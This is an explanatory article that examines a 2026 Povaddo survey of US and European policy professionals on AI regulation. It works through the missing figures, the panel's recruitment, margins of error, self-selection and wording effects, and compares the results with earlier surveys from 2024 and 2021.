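# The 2026 Povaddo survey of policy professionals on AI regulation

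## What did Povaddo ask, whom did it ask, and what did they answer?

Povaddo, a research firm in St. Louis, surveyed people who work on public policy in the United States and Europe about artificial intelligence (AI), and announced the survey on 3 May 2026. According to the headlines, nine in ten of 301 respondents say AI regulation is a must, and respondents think governments are falling short. Four in ten US respondents reportedly call AI an existential threat, a term that strictly means a danger of human extinction or permanent collapse.

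None of those numbers appears in the announcement. Povaddo (2026) listed the study's subjects, length and price, but no percentages, sample size, question wording or survey dates. A trade report of 20 May, Daily Research News' *Povaddo Launches Public Policy Omnibus* (2026), repeats the facts about the firm and has no survey figures either. Both mention a summary of selected findings on Povaddo's website, which is the most likely source of the headlines. There is no particular reason to think that anyone made the numbers up, but for now they are second-hand, and a percentage is hard to interpret without its question.

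### The firm and its panel

Povaddo is an opinion research firm that William Stewart founded in 2009. It specialises in what it calls policy elites, and much of its work is custom research for single clients. A company that faces a new rule or worries about its reputation in Washington can pay Povaddo to find out what people in the policy world think.

Povaddo surveys "public policy professionals", which it defines as people who "shape, influence, and analyze public policy" in their daily work. Read literally, this definition includes congressional aides, ministry officials, think-tank researchers and lobbyists for software companies. It doesn't require any knowledge of AI, so someone who works on farm subsidies would qualify.

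Povaddo's respondents have a line of work in common. Headline writers tend to call such people "policy insiders" or "experts", but both terms imply more than the definition does. "Insider" suggests closeness to decisions, and "expert", in a story about AI, suggests expertise in AI. Market researchers also use "insider" as a label. *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026), on the website of Agility PR Solutions, describes a survey whose respondents came from a panel of Washington "policy insiders" that the firm Quadrant Strategies owns and runs.

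Povaddo finds policy professionals to survey through its research panel, a standing list of people who have agreed to answer surveys. A firm with a panel generally recruits members and checks who they are, then for each study invites some or all of them and collects answers until it has the number it wants. Povaddo started its panel in 2018 and now puts it at nearly 5,000 people worldwide, including more than 2,000 in the United States. It says that it verifies every member individually and that many are former elected officials, including some former members of Congress.

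Povaddo does not say how many of its panel members are former officials or how many are in Europe. By subtraction, fewer than 3,000 members are outside the United States, including those in Europe. If 301 members did answer the AI survey, they were about 6% of the whole panel.

Verification helps address a real concern about online surveys, which is that respondents may be bots or may only pretend to have the job in question. It doesn't show whether the people who joined the panel, and the few who then answered questions about AI, think like their colleagues who did neither. Even a panel that includes former members of Congress may lean one way.

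### What the survey asked

Povaddo named four subjects in its announcement: AI regulation, the impact on the labour market, the risk of misinformation, and the "broader existential concerns of the policy community". The table lists them with the reported results.

| Subject | Povaddo's announcement | Headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Need for regulation | Subject named, no figure | Nine in ten of 301 respondents |
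| Performance of governments | No separate mention | "Falling short", share unclear |
| Jobs | Subject named, no figure | No figure |
| Misinformation | Subject named, no figure | No figure |
| Existential threat | "Existential concerns", no figure | Four in ten, US respondents only |

Povaddo asked about jobs and misinformation, but it is unclear how it framed the questions or what respondents answered. A question about labour-market impact might ask whether AI will destroy jobs, create them or change them, and a respondent could sensibly agree to all three. When Povaddo asked policy professionals about the workforce in 2024, the trade publication CIO Dive reported mixed feelings. Alarming headlines on the survey's other subjects don't show that respondents were worried about these two.

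The figure on existential threat covers only the Americans. Povaddo also surveyed Europeans, but no European figure accompanies the American one, perhaps because whoever selected it was writing for American readers. The headline therefore cannot support a comparison between the two regions. The number of Americans surveyed is also unknown. If the 301 respondents were divided evenly between the regions, about 150 were American, and four in ten of them would be about 60 people.

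Povaddo had a finished 38-page report on sale by 3 May, so respondents must have answered before then, but the announcement does not include the survey dates. The dates matter more for AI than for most subjects because the technology and the politics around it can change considerably in a few months. Anyone comparing this survey with another needs to know which events had happened before respondents answered.

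### Nine in ten of whom, and about what?

The main headline combines two opinions, that AI needs regulation and that governments are not providing it. A person can hold the first and still think the government is regulating AI tolerably well, so it matters whether "nine in ten" applies to both.

The announcement of the 2026 survey does not settle whether nine in ten respondents both wanted more AI regulation and faulted governments, but Povaddo's 2024 survey suggests they probably did not. That survey asked about the two opinions separately. It found that 82% thought AI needed more government regulation and 68% thought their country's current AI laws were insufficient, so between 50% (82 plus 68, minus 100) and 68% held both opinions. For nine in ten to hold both in 2026, dissatisfaction with governments would have had to rise from roughly two-thirds to at least 90%. That could have happened,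 but it would be a striking finding, and Povaddo would be expected to publicize it with its own number. It is safer to read "nine in ten" as the share who see a need for regulation and to treat the share who fault governments as unknown.

The wording of the regulation question matters just as much. In 2024 the proposition was that AI needs *more* government regulation. The reported headline for 2026 is that AI *must* have regulation, which is a weaker claim, since someone content with the current rules will agree with it but may well disagree that AI needs more. If Povaddo changed the question in this way, the change alone could produce a higher figure. If it kept the old question and a headline writer shortened it, then nine in ten respondents want governments to regulate AI further, which is a much stronger result.

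Where respondents live also matters, because the two regions have different laws. The European Union has a single AI law, the AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages. The European Commission presented it as the "first ever" legal framework on AI (quoted in Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025, *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*). The United States has relied on presidential orders and state laws. In 2025, the Trump administration issued an AI Action Plan that could make states choose between enforcing their own AI rules and keeping federal funding, the trade magazine Government Technology reported.

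A policy professional in Brussels who says that AI must have regulation may therefore be defending an existing law, while one in Washington may be asking for a new one. A single percentage for both hides that difference. Povaddo also refers only to "Europe", never to the European Union, and does not list the countries included. If the sample includes Britons, it includes people whose government chose a third approach, which Fortune described in 2025 as leaving AI to the regulators of each sector, with no overarching framework.

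### Is 301 the right number?

Povaddo's 2024 survey also had 301 respondents, according to the firm's own release about that survey, and CIO Dive repeated the figure. Povaddo's announcement of the 2026 survey gives no sample size.

The two surveys could have the same total by coincidence. Research firms like round targets, and a firm that closes its surveys at about 300 answers could easily end up with 301 twice. Povaddo seems to use round targets, since the survey service it launched in May offers samples of exactly 200. Or someone writing about the new survey may have taken the number from coverage of the 2024 survey, which is still easy to find online and has nearly the same subject. The nine-in-ten figure doesn't look like it was carried over, because the nearest equivalent in 2024 was 82%.

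The respondents' locations could help to tell the surveys apart. Povaddo described the 2024 respondents as policy professionals from around the world, whereas the 2026 study covers the United States and Europe. An article that mentions 301 *global* professionals is almost certainly about the 2024 survey, whatever the article's date. The figure of 301 is otherwise unconfirmed. If it is wrong, the percentages could still be right, but any count of people or margin of error calculated from it would be wrong too.

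### What "existential threat" might have meant to the respondents

In its strict sense, the term covers human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. In ordinary speech, it can also mean any very grave danger, such as the "existential threat" that falling advertising poses to a newspaper. A survey respondent might have either sense in mind, and which is more likely depends on the question.

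A headline can add to what a poll's respondents said. Meyer (2023), in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*, reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of respondents thought that AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed. The 61% agreed that a threat was possible, but the headline sounds as if they held a settled view that AI is one. Plenty of people would accept the first claim and hesitate over the second, and a reader who saw only the headline would not know which one the 61% had accepted.

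The wording of the question behind Povaddo's four-in-ten figure is missing. The firm refers to the "existential concerns of the policy community", which could mean extinction, the survival of democracy or the future of the respondents' own profession. Respondents may have agreed or disagreed with a statement, picked AI from a list of dangers, or rated it on a scale whose top two steps were later added together. Each method would tend to produce a different percentage from the same people.

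There is some reason to suspect a looser sense of "existential threat." *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, links the threat to generally intelligent systems that match or surpass human abilities. It describes policymakers as inclined to dismiss such concerns as overblown and speculative, and notes that they moved away from the subject at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. If that was accurate, it would be remarkable for four in ten American policy professionals to express the strict view a year or so later. Opinion may have shifted that far, and policy professionals are a broader group than the policymakers Brookings had in mind, but a vaguer question would explain the figure more simply.

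### What is free and what costs money

Povaddo offers the announcement and a summary of selected findings for free and charges $500 for the complete 38-page report. That report may well include the exact questions, the fieldwork dates and the regional breakdown, so the gaps noted above in the free material do not show that the firm kept poor records.

Povaddo also used the survey to promote a product. Its 3 May release mainly announced the Povaddo Panel Omnibus and presented the AI survey further down as an example of what the panel can deliver. In an omnibus survey, several clients each buy a few questions on a shared questionnaire and split the cost of reaching respondents. Povaddo charges $4,500 for five questions to 200 policy professionals in either the United States or Europe, and $8,000 for both audiences. The price includes advice on wording and the headline results, in total and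 for the main subgroups, within two weeks. Povaddo scheduled three omnibus rounds for 2026, starting on 15 June, so the AI survey was not one of them.

Povaddo's announcement takes no side on AI regulation. The firm sells access to an audience, and in the release Stewart said that many senior managers are keen to measure their organisation's reputation among "this elite audience". That gives Povaddo a reason to present its respondents as important and to lead with results that people will repeat. This probably affects which answers it releases for free more than it affects the answers themselves. Nine in ten and four in ten are the sort of figures people repeat, and an even split would make a poorer advertisement. The free material therefore probably contains the more dramatic findings from the 38 pages.

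Other pollsters publish more about their surveys than Povaddo does. Four days after Povaddo's announcement, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center released the headline results of its own AI survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The opening page gives the field dates (17 February to 20 March 2026), sample size (1,330 US adults), weighting method and margin of error (three to four percentage points). Annenberg surveyed the general public, which is easier to sample than former members of Congress, and a university centre does not depend on selling its reports. But Povaddo could add its dates, sample size and a question to its announcement in three lines, without giving away anything a client would pay for.

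## How far can about 300 answers from such a panel be trusted?

Three hundred answers can measure an opinion fairly well if the right 300 people give them. Pollsters express the uncertainty that comes from chance as a margin of error, a range around each percentage. The standard formula is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If a pollster drew 100 samples in the same way, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share.

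For the headline figure, the share p is 0.9 and the sample size n is 301. The square root of 0.09/301 is 0.0173, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true share could therefore be from roughly 87% to 93%.

The 40% figure on existential threat comes from fewer people, so its margin of error is wider. If 150 of the respondents were American, the margin would be 7.8 points, for a range of about 32% to 48%. It would be 9.6 points with 100 Americans and 6.8 with 200.

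Even these margins are probably too small. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016), the professional body for American pollsters, warned in its guidance that the simple formula understates the error in many surveys and perhaps in most. One reason is weighting, in which a pollster counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population. The usual correction multiplies the margin by the square root of the "design effect", a number that grows as the weights become more uneven. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.68 for its 2026 survey of 1,330 adults, which raises the margin from 2.7 points to 3.5. The same design effect would give Povaddo margins of 4.4 points for the main headline and about 10 for the American one.

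### Why the formula does not strictly apply

The formula holds for a probability sample, in which the pollster knows every member's chance of selection. Raynes and Marlar (2026) explained for the polling firm Gallup, in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, that such a sample starts from a known list on which everyone has a chance above zero. According to AAPOR (2022), the list should cover all or almost all of the population, as a list of every residential address in a country does. In an opt-in sample, people select themselves, and nobody knows their chances of selection.

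A standing online panel can meet these conditions. Annenberg used a probability-based one, whose recruiters chose at random whom to approach. Povaddo has not explained how it finds its members. They may apply, or the firm may approach them by name. Either way, the panel consists of people who agreed to join, out of an unknown number who could have joined.

Povaddo could not easily do better, because no list of all policy professionals exists. A pollster could draw a random sample from a register of lobbyists or a directory of legislative staff, but the results would describe only that group. A think-tank researcher in Warsaw may not be on any list, and it is a matter of judgement whether a company lawyer who spends one day a week on regulation counts as a policy professional.

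The missing list also makes the sample hard to correct afterwards. Annenberg could weight its answers because official statistics show how many American adults are women or live in the South. Nobody has counted how many policy professionals are lobbyists, so if lobbyists made up half of Povaddo's respondents, there would be no way to tell whether that was too many. Weighting has limits even where good statistics exist. CivicPanel, a volunteer panel at Rutgers University, weights its results by gender, race, age and geography, but they are still "not scientifically projectable to the larger population", according to its *Methodology*.

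Pollsters disagree about whether to publish a margin of error for such samples. AAPOR relaxed its rules in 2015 and now accepts a measure of precision if the pollster explains the statistical model behind it and how its assumptions were checked. But in *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), a talk at AAPOR's conference, the pollster Gary Langer told researchers to stop claiming a calculable margin for opt-in samples. Some firms instead print a "credibility interval", which has the same plus-or-minus form, but AAPOR cautions in *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) that it relies on assumptions that may be difficult to validate.

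For Povaddo's survey, 3.4 points is best read as the minimum error, because it is roughly what would remain even if the people who answered were no different from those who didn't.

### If supporters of regulation answered more often

Self-selection biases a survey when the people who choose to answer differ from those who do not. Suppose Povaddo invited 1,100 policy professionals, of whom 900 thought AI must be regulated and 200 did not. True support would be 82%. If 30% of the supporters and 15% of the others answered, Povaddo would have received 270 answers in favour and 30 against, and would have reported 90% support.

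The firm could easily miss such a gap, because it has only the 300 answers and no record of what the other 800 people think.

A reported share of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in favour. Dividing those odds by how many times as likely supporters were to answer as everyone else gives the true odds. If supporters were twice as likely to answer, the true odds are 4.5 to 1, or 82% support. If they were three times as likely, true support is 75%. True support would be below half only if supporters were more than nine times as likely to answer. An evenly split group of 1,500 would produce 300 answers with 90% in favour if 36% of supporters and only 4% of the others responded.

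A ratio that high could build up in stages, since a threefold gap in who joins the panel and another in who answers the survey would multiply to nine. But Povaddo set up its panel in 2018 to ask about public policy in general, so few people can have joined because of their views on AI. A gap is more likely to arise in who answers, because members who care about AI may be quicker to respond. Those members would also include committed opponents of regulation, such as lobbyists fighting an AI bill. If the invitation did not name the subject, opinions about AI could hardly have affected who opened it.

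Povaddo's 2024 survey offers a little evidence against the idea that the panel attracts people who dislike AI. It found strong support for regulation, but 86% of respondents also thought AI was generally moving in the right direction, and 78% thought its potential benefits outweighed its risks. A twofold gap in 2026 is still quite possible, but a ninefold gap is very hard to believe.

More respondents would not solve this problem. Dominitz and Manski (2024) proposed that pollsters report a "total margin of error" that covers all sources of error, including chance. It is the square root of the largest plausible mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the sampling variance. In the example with 1,100 invitations, the bias is 8.2 points and the standard error (the usual margin before multiplying by 1.96) is 1.7, so the total is about 8.4. With ten times as many respondents, the total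 would only fall to about 8.2.

Self-selection can make a survey look more precise than it is. The margin of error shrinks as a result moves further from 50%, so if self-selection raised a true 82% to 90%, the calculated margin would fall from 4.4 points to 3.4. AAPOR noted a similar problem with more sophisticated methods, which underestimate the error when the people who opt in are too alike.

### False and careless respondents

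When researchers look for a rare group in an ordinary online panel, impostors can outnumber the real members. Suppose one adult in 500 works on public policy. A panel of 10,000 people would then contain 20 policy professionals. If only 1% of the panel falsely claimed the job to qualify for a paid survey, there would be 100 impostors, or five for every real policy professional.

One per cent is a modest guess. In November 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 American adults from opt-in sources and included some trap questions. Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station and 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker. Povaddo's individual verification of its members therefore matters a good deal.

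Pew also tested an identity check that kept only respondents whose names and addresses it could match to a voter file, and it did badly. The share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, a sign of careless or dishonest answering, rose from 7% to 12%. Many honest people had declined to give their details, while some bogus respondents had supplied details that matched a real voter. Povaddo checks people before they join, and a former member of Congress is easier to verify than an anonymous adult, so the result doesn't apply directly. But a verified official can still rush through a questionnaire, or hand it to an assistant or an AI agent.

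Langer gave two further reasons for caution. Researchers checking several online panels for AI bots found signs of them in 6% to 20% of cases, and in 41% in one panel. In 2026 the British pollster YouGov admitted that it had not properly applied some of its fraud checks to a survey that appeared to show a religious revival among young people. Its client, the Bible Society, could not inspect the checks and had relied on YouGov's assurances. Readers of Povaddo's survey are in much the same position. Langer also cited a 2026 comparison that counts in Povaddo's favour, in which providers with their own panels delivered better data than marketplaces that pool respondents from many sources.

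### What the wording can do

The difference between "AI must be regulated" and "AI needs more regulation" could matter more than all the sampling problems. Annenberg asked respondents whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five per cent said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much.

Adding the first two figures gives 91%. Most of those people could presumably agree that AI must be regulated, although some who chose "about the right amount" may have been content with very few rules. If a pollster asked only whether AI must be regulated, nine in ten people could therefore say yes even though only two-thirds want more regulation. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cited an even higher figure for a similarly general statement, with 97% of Americans agreeing that AI safety and security should be subject to rules.

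Similar questions on the same subject can produce quite different numbers. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from that year, each with its own wording. The share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. The polls also differed in dates and samples, so wording may not account for the whole spread.

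Experiments can isolate one effect of wording, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts randomly gave each respondent one of two opposite claims, for example that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump or that he had not. People who tend to agree will accept whichever claim they see. For some conspiracy theories, this tendency raised the apparent number of believers by more than half.

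Policy professionals are mostly well educated, but education may not make people read survey questions more carefully. A corrected analysis of Hill and Roberts' data suggested that people with postgraduate degrees were the most inclined to agree with a statement. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports a repeat of the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people from the original survey marketplace and 3,036 from a better panel. On the marketplace, reversing the statement changed agreement by about 12 points, and people who claimed postgraduate degrees were again the most affected. In the better panel, the effect was about 5 points and had no link with education. The likely explanation is that some marketplace respondents were lying about their degrees and clicking "agree" without much thought.

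If Povaddo's verified members resemble the people in the better panel, the tendency to agree might account for up to 5 points of the main headline figure, lowering it from 90% to 85%. This estimate is rough because the experiments used factual claims that many respondents knew little about, and people who work on policy probably have firmer opinions about regulation. Povaddo could have avoided the problem by offering a choice between policies, as the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) did with American voters.

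Some answers are also close to random. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* (2026), the political scientists Libby Jenke and Gary King found, across 59 surveys, that about 23% of respondents change their answer when asked the identical question twice in one survey. Random answers pull a lopsided result towards the middle, so they would tend to understate a consensus and overstate a minority opinion. With a flip rate of 23%, a reported 40% would correspond to a true share of about 36%. A yes/no question that gets 90% agreement both times cannot have a flip rate above 20%, since at most 10% of respondents can switch in each direction. If Povaddo's question had two answers and the 90% is right, its respondents were probably steadier than average.

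### The case for asking anyway

A random sample of the public would include almost no policy professionals. If one adult in 500 does this work, Annenberg's 1,330 respondents included two or three of them, and a pollster would need about 150,000 interviews to reach 301. Pollsters who want to survey this group therefore have to use a panel, a membership list or personal contacts.

Other organisations that survey such groups face the same difficulty. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a society of policy researchers, collected 322 responses from members and non-members for its *2026 AI Survey* (2026). It had a membership list to sample from, but opening the survey to non-members meant that it no longer had a defined population. A report on AI policy by the law firm Clifford Chance and the communications consultancy Milltown Partners (2021) used answers from 1,000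 technology policy professionals in four countries, all from Milltown's own panel. That sample is more than three times the size of Povaddo's, but a larger sample does not reduce the bias from self-selection.

Researchers can also ask experts for their reasons instead of measuring percentages. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) uses the Delphi method to find where specialists disagree about AI governance in Europe. In this method, experts typically answer in rounds and respond to one another's views. This is better for understanding a dispute, but it can't show how common each opinion is.

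Methodologists have mostly tested opt-in panels on the general public, where they can compare the answers with official statistics or election results. Langer listed many studies in which opt-in samples were less accurate than probability samples and several in which weighting did not reliably help. There is no official benchmark for policy professionals, so nobody can say whether Povaddo's panel is better or worse than a typical opt-in panel. According to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*, an AAPOR task force acknowledged that an opt-in panel is sometimes "an appropriate choice", because not all research needs precise estimates of a population.

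Povaddo could easily reduce the doubt by publishing its response rate. *12 Touchpoints of Transparency*, by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, lists response rates among the things a panel should disclose, along with dropout and the number of active members. If Povaddo invited 400 people and 301 answered, at least 68% of those invited support regulation, even if everyone who didn't answer opposes it. If it invited all of its nearly 5,000 members, that minimum is only about 5%.

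### Which headline holds up

The table applies the odds rule to both reported percentages. Each row shows what the true share would be if people who hold the opinion were more or less likely to answer than people who don't hold it.

| Likelihood of answering, compared with people who disagree | True share if the survey shows 90% | True share if the survey shows 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 95% | 57% |
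| Equally likely | 90% | 40% |
| Twice as likely | 82% | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 75% | 18% |
| Nine times as likely | 50% | 7% |

If the reported 90% is genuine, the survey is good evidence that a large majority of policy professionals think AI must be regulated. Self-selection and respondents' tendency to agree with statements could together have inflated the figure from about 75%, which would still be a large majority. The survey does not show that nine in ten want *more* regulation.

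There is no reported percentage to test for the claim that governments are falling short. If the share were still 68%, as in 2024, but people who agreed had been twice as likely to respond, the true share would be 52%, barely a majority. The claim does have some outside support. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, almost all the foreign policy experts agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI.

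The four-in-ten figure is the least reliable. If very worried people were twice as likely as others to respond, the true share among American policy professionals could be a quarter, and if they were half as likely, it could be well over half. The margin of error adds at least 7 or 8 points either way if about 150 Americans answered. A loosely worded question could also have raised the figure. It is reasonable to conclude that a fair number of the Americans who answered were very worried about AI, but the survey can't show whether that view is common in their profession.

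## What had changed since Povaddo's 2024 survey?

In 2024, 82% of the policy professionals Povaddo surveyed said that AI needed more government regulation. If the reported 2026 figure of nine in ten is right, support seems to have risen by about eight points in two years.

Povaddo ran the earlier survey online from 28 March to 18 April 2024, with 301 members of its panel from around the world. It funded the work itself and collaborated with Potash Global Strategy, a Brussels firm. According to a January 2025 CIO Dive article, the report came out in December 2024, about eight months after the survey closed. When the survey ran, Joe Biden was US president and the EU's AI Act had not yet entered into force.

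### What policy professionals thought in 2024

Among respondents, 86% approved of AI's direction and 82% wanted more regulation, so at least 68% must have held both opinions.

Fewer people, 68%, said their own country's laws did not do enough to protect the community, the environment and businesses, so at least 14% wanted more regulation but did not call the current laws insufficient. Some of them may not have known their country's laws well, and others may have thought more regulation was desirable but not urgent.

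Povaddo also asked whether AI would help or hurt in particular areas, and reported results for 14. Most respondents expected AI to help the global economy and their own country's economy, environment, education and physical health. They were more pessimistic about global security and stability, democracy, personal freedom and journalism. They were divided on the workforce, mental health, public safety, personal happiness, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Hope about the economy is consistent with uncertainty about the workforce, because an economy can grow while many workers lose their jobs.

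The firm's release has no percentages for these areas, which makes the pessimism hard to gauge. Povaddo wrote that "most" respondents expected AI to help the economy, but only that respondents were "more likely" to expect harm to democracy. The second phrase would fit a split of 45% to 35%, with the rest undecided.

According to CIO Dive, about a quarter of respondents to the 2024 survey thought proper legislation would take three to four years to come into effect, and about another quarter thought it would take longer. Three years from April 2024 is April 2027, so about half of the respondents would not have expected proper legislation to be in effect when Povaddo published its next survey in May 2026.

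Most respondents had a positive view of AI companies, although about 44% said that the companies were not taking data security and privacy seriously.

### Was it the first survey of its kind?

William Stewart, Povaddo's founder, called the 2024 study "a first-ever survey among global public policy professionals" on AI, which is true only on a narrow reading. Clifford Chance's *Our Relationship with AI* (2021) reports a survey that the law firm commissioned with Milltown Partners almost three years before Povaddo's. YouGov interviewed 1,023 technology policy professionals in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany between 24 June and 9 July 2021. They worked in government departments, elected politics, campaign groups, think tanks, universities, technology companies and elsewhere. Only the 639 with a specific interest in AI answered the questions about it, but that is still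 about twice as many people as Povaddo surveyed.

Stewart could fairly reply that four Western countries don't represent the whole world, and that people who work on technology policy are a narrower group than people who work on public policy. But the 2026 survey covered only the United States and Europe, so geographically it is more like the 2021 survey than Povaddo's 2024 survey.

The 2021 respondents were also hopeful about AI and in favour of regulating it. Clifford Chance reported that 66% expected AI's effect on society to be more positive than negative, and 22% expected the reverse. Eighty-five per cent supported requiring high-risk AI systems to be registered in a government or EU database, and 82% wanted companies to tell users when they were dealing with an AI system. But only 33% thought countries were likely to get AI regulation right, and 67% expected companies to find ways around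 the rules.

In the same survey, 78% said the ethical use of AI should be a priority for new legislation, behind cybersecurity at 94% and data protection at 92%. Only 33% called the ethical use of AI a top priority. The 78% and Povaddo's 82% and 90% don't show five years of steadily growing support, because the three figures come from different questions and different groups of people. A person can want more AI regulation without thinking it should be a priority.

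Comparing worries about extinction would mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that concern fell. In 2021, 70% of respondents expected a significant or moderate impact from the "existential risk posed by humans losing control", while four in ten Americans reportedly called AI an existential threat in 2026. Policy professionals are unlikely to have become so much calmer in five years. The 2021 question let respondents choose "moderate", which is a much easier answer to give than calling AI a threat to human existence.

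The 2021 report also has some careless errors. The answers in one chart add up to 136% and seem to be printed under the wrong question. The report's broad findings are probably sound, but small differences between its figures don't deserve much weight.

### The two Povaddo surveys side by side

| Item | 2024 | 2026, as announced or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 301, worldwide | 301 (unconfirmed), United States and Europe |
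| Regulation | 82% say AI needs more | Nine in ten say AI must have it |
| Governments | 68% call current laws insufficient | "Falling short", share unclear |
| Work | Divided on the workforce | Subject covered, no figure |
| Misinformation | No figure; pessimism about journalism | Subject covered, no figure |
| Existential threat | No figure | Four in ten US respondents |
| Direction of AI | 86% say the right one | No figure |
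| Benefits and risks | 78% say benefits are greater | No figure |

Regulation is the only subject with a percentage for both years, so any claim that opinion has changed depends on that one pair of numbers. Figures for the last two rows would have made such a claim much easier to assess. If far fewer respondents in 2026 than in 2024 thought that AI was moving in the right direction, for example, a growing demand for regulation would be easier to believe.

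### Could the eight points be chance?

Both percentages have a margin of error, and the margin for the difference between them combines the two:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. For 2024, 0.82 × 0.18/301 is 0.00049. For 2026, 0.90 × 0.10/301 is 0.00030. The square root of their sum is 0.028, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. The rise is therefore 8 points, give or take 5.5, or between 2.5 and 13.5 points. If support had been the same in both years, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 200 pairs of surveys.

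That result is less certain if "nine in ten" is rounded, as it may be. If the exact figure was 87%, the rise would be 5 points with a margin of 5.8, and chance could explain it. Uneven weighting could also widen the margin. With a design effect of 1.68, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported for its own survey, the margin on the 8-point rise would be 7.1 points.

Self-selection could have hidden part of a rise in support or created the appearance of one. If supporters of regulation were twice as likely as other people to answer in both years, true support rose from about 70% to 82%, a larger rise than the surveys show. But if supporters were twice as likely to answer in 2026 and no more likely than others in 2024, support did not rise. AI was a bigger political subject by 2026, so panel members with strong opinions may have been keener to take part.

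### Different countries

Even if the change is not due to chance, it may come from differences in whom Povaddo surveyed. The 2024 survey included people from developing countries, and Povaddo found them more optimistic about AI than people from developed countries. The firm did not publish how large the gap was or how many respondents were in each group.

Surveys of the general public show the same pattern. GZERO Media (2026) described international results from June 2026 in which the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports that in an August and September 2025 survey of 61,316 people in 32 countries, 58% of respondents in the Global South expected AI to create more jobs than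 it destroys, compared with 35% in the Global North.

Suppose that optimists are less eager for regulation, and that a third of Povaddo's 2024 respondents came from developing countries. If 74% of that third wanted more regulation and 86% of the other respondents did, the total would be the 82% that Povaddo reported. A second survey that left out developing countries would then find 86%, even if nobody had changed their mind. That would account for four points of the apparent eight-point rise, and chance could easily explain the rest.

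Support in developed countries was 82% plus the gap between the two groups multiplied by the developing countries' share of the sample. If developing countries made up a third of the sample, the gap would have to be 24 points to explain all eight points, with 90% support in developed countries and 66% in developing ones. The gap in expectations about jobs was about that wide, but there is no evidence of such a wide gap on regulation.

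There may be no gap on regulation. Povaddo's respondents showed that people can be optimistic about AI and still want more rules. In the 2021 survey, Clifford Chance found that German policy professionals were the most positive about AI and the least inclined to want strong regulation, which supports the assumption. But the French were more positive than the Americans, and they were keener than average on strong rules for several uses of AI. Respondents in developing countries may also have wanted more regulation because their countries had less of it. In that case, leaving them out would have lowered the 2026 figure, and the true rise would be larger than eight points.

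The change in countries surveyed probably matters more for the claim that governments are falling short. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI, found that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while people in North America and Europe are more sceptical. If policy professionals in those regions share these views, a survey limited to the United States and Europe would find more dissatisfaction than a worldwide one, even if opinions had not changed.

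The balance between Americans and Europeans in each sample also matters. In 2021, Clifford Chance found that about 20% of American and British policy professionals thought countries would get AI regulation right, compared with 56% of the French. If Americans replaced French respondents who made up a tenth of the whole sample, the overall share would fall by about 3.6 points. More recent polling of the public also shows a divide. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Povaddo has not said how many Americans and Europeans answered either survey.

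### Different questions

If Povaddo replaced the 2024 statement that AI needs more regulation with the weaker statement that AI must be regulated, that change could explain the rise more simply than the countries surveyed can.

In 2024, 82% of respondents said that AI needed more regulation. Fewer than half of the other 18% would have to agree with the weaker statement, that AI must be regulated, for its support to reach 90%. That seems likely. When Annenberg asked American adults about government regulation of AI in early 2026, about three-quarters of those who did not answer "too little" said "about the right amount". If Povaddo's 18% were divided in the same way, and those content with the rules agreed that AI must be regulated, the weaker statement would have had about 96% support in 2024, and nine in ten in 2026 would be a slight fall. The estimate is rough because it applies answers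 from the American public to policy professionals around the world, but it shows that a change of wording could easily produce an eight-point rise.

Even with identical wording, the two surveys would not have been fully comparable, because "more regulation" means more than there is at the time, and the rules changed between them. The EU's AI Act began to take effect in stages, while in the United States Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. A European who wanted more regulation in 2024 might have been satisfied by 2026, and an American who had been satisfied might have started to want more. If these changes cancelled out, the combined figure would look stable even though many people had changed their answer.

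Annenberg measured a trend more cleanly. After its survey in early 2026, it asked 1,320 American adults the same core AI questions in June and July, and published both sets of answers together under each question. Readers can check that the wording matches and see how each party and age group answered.

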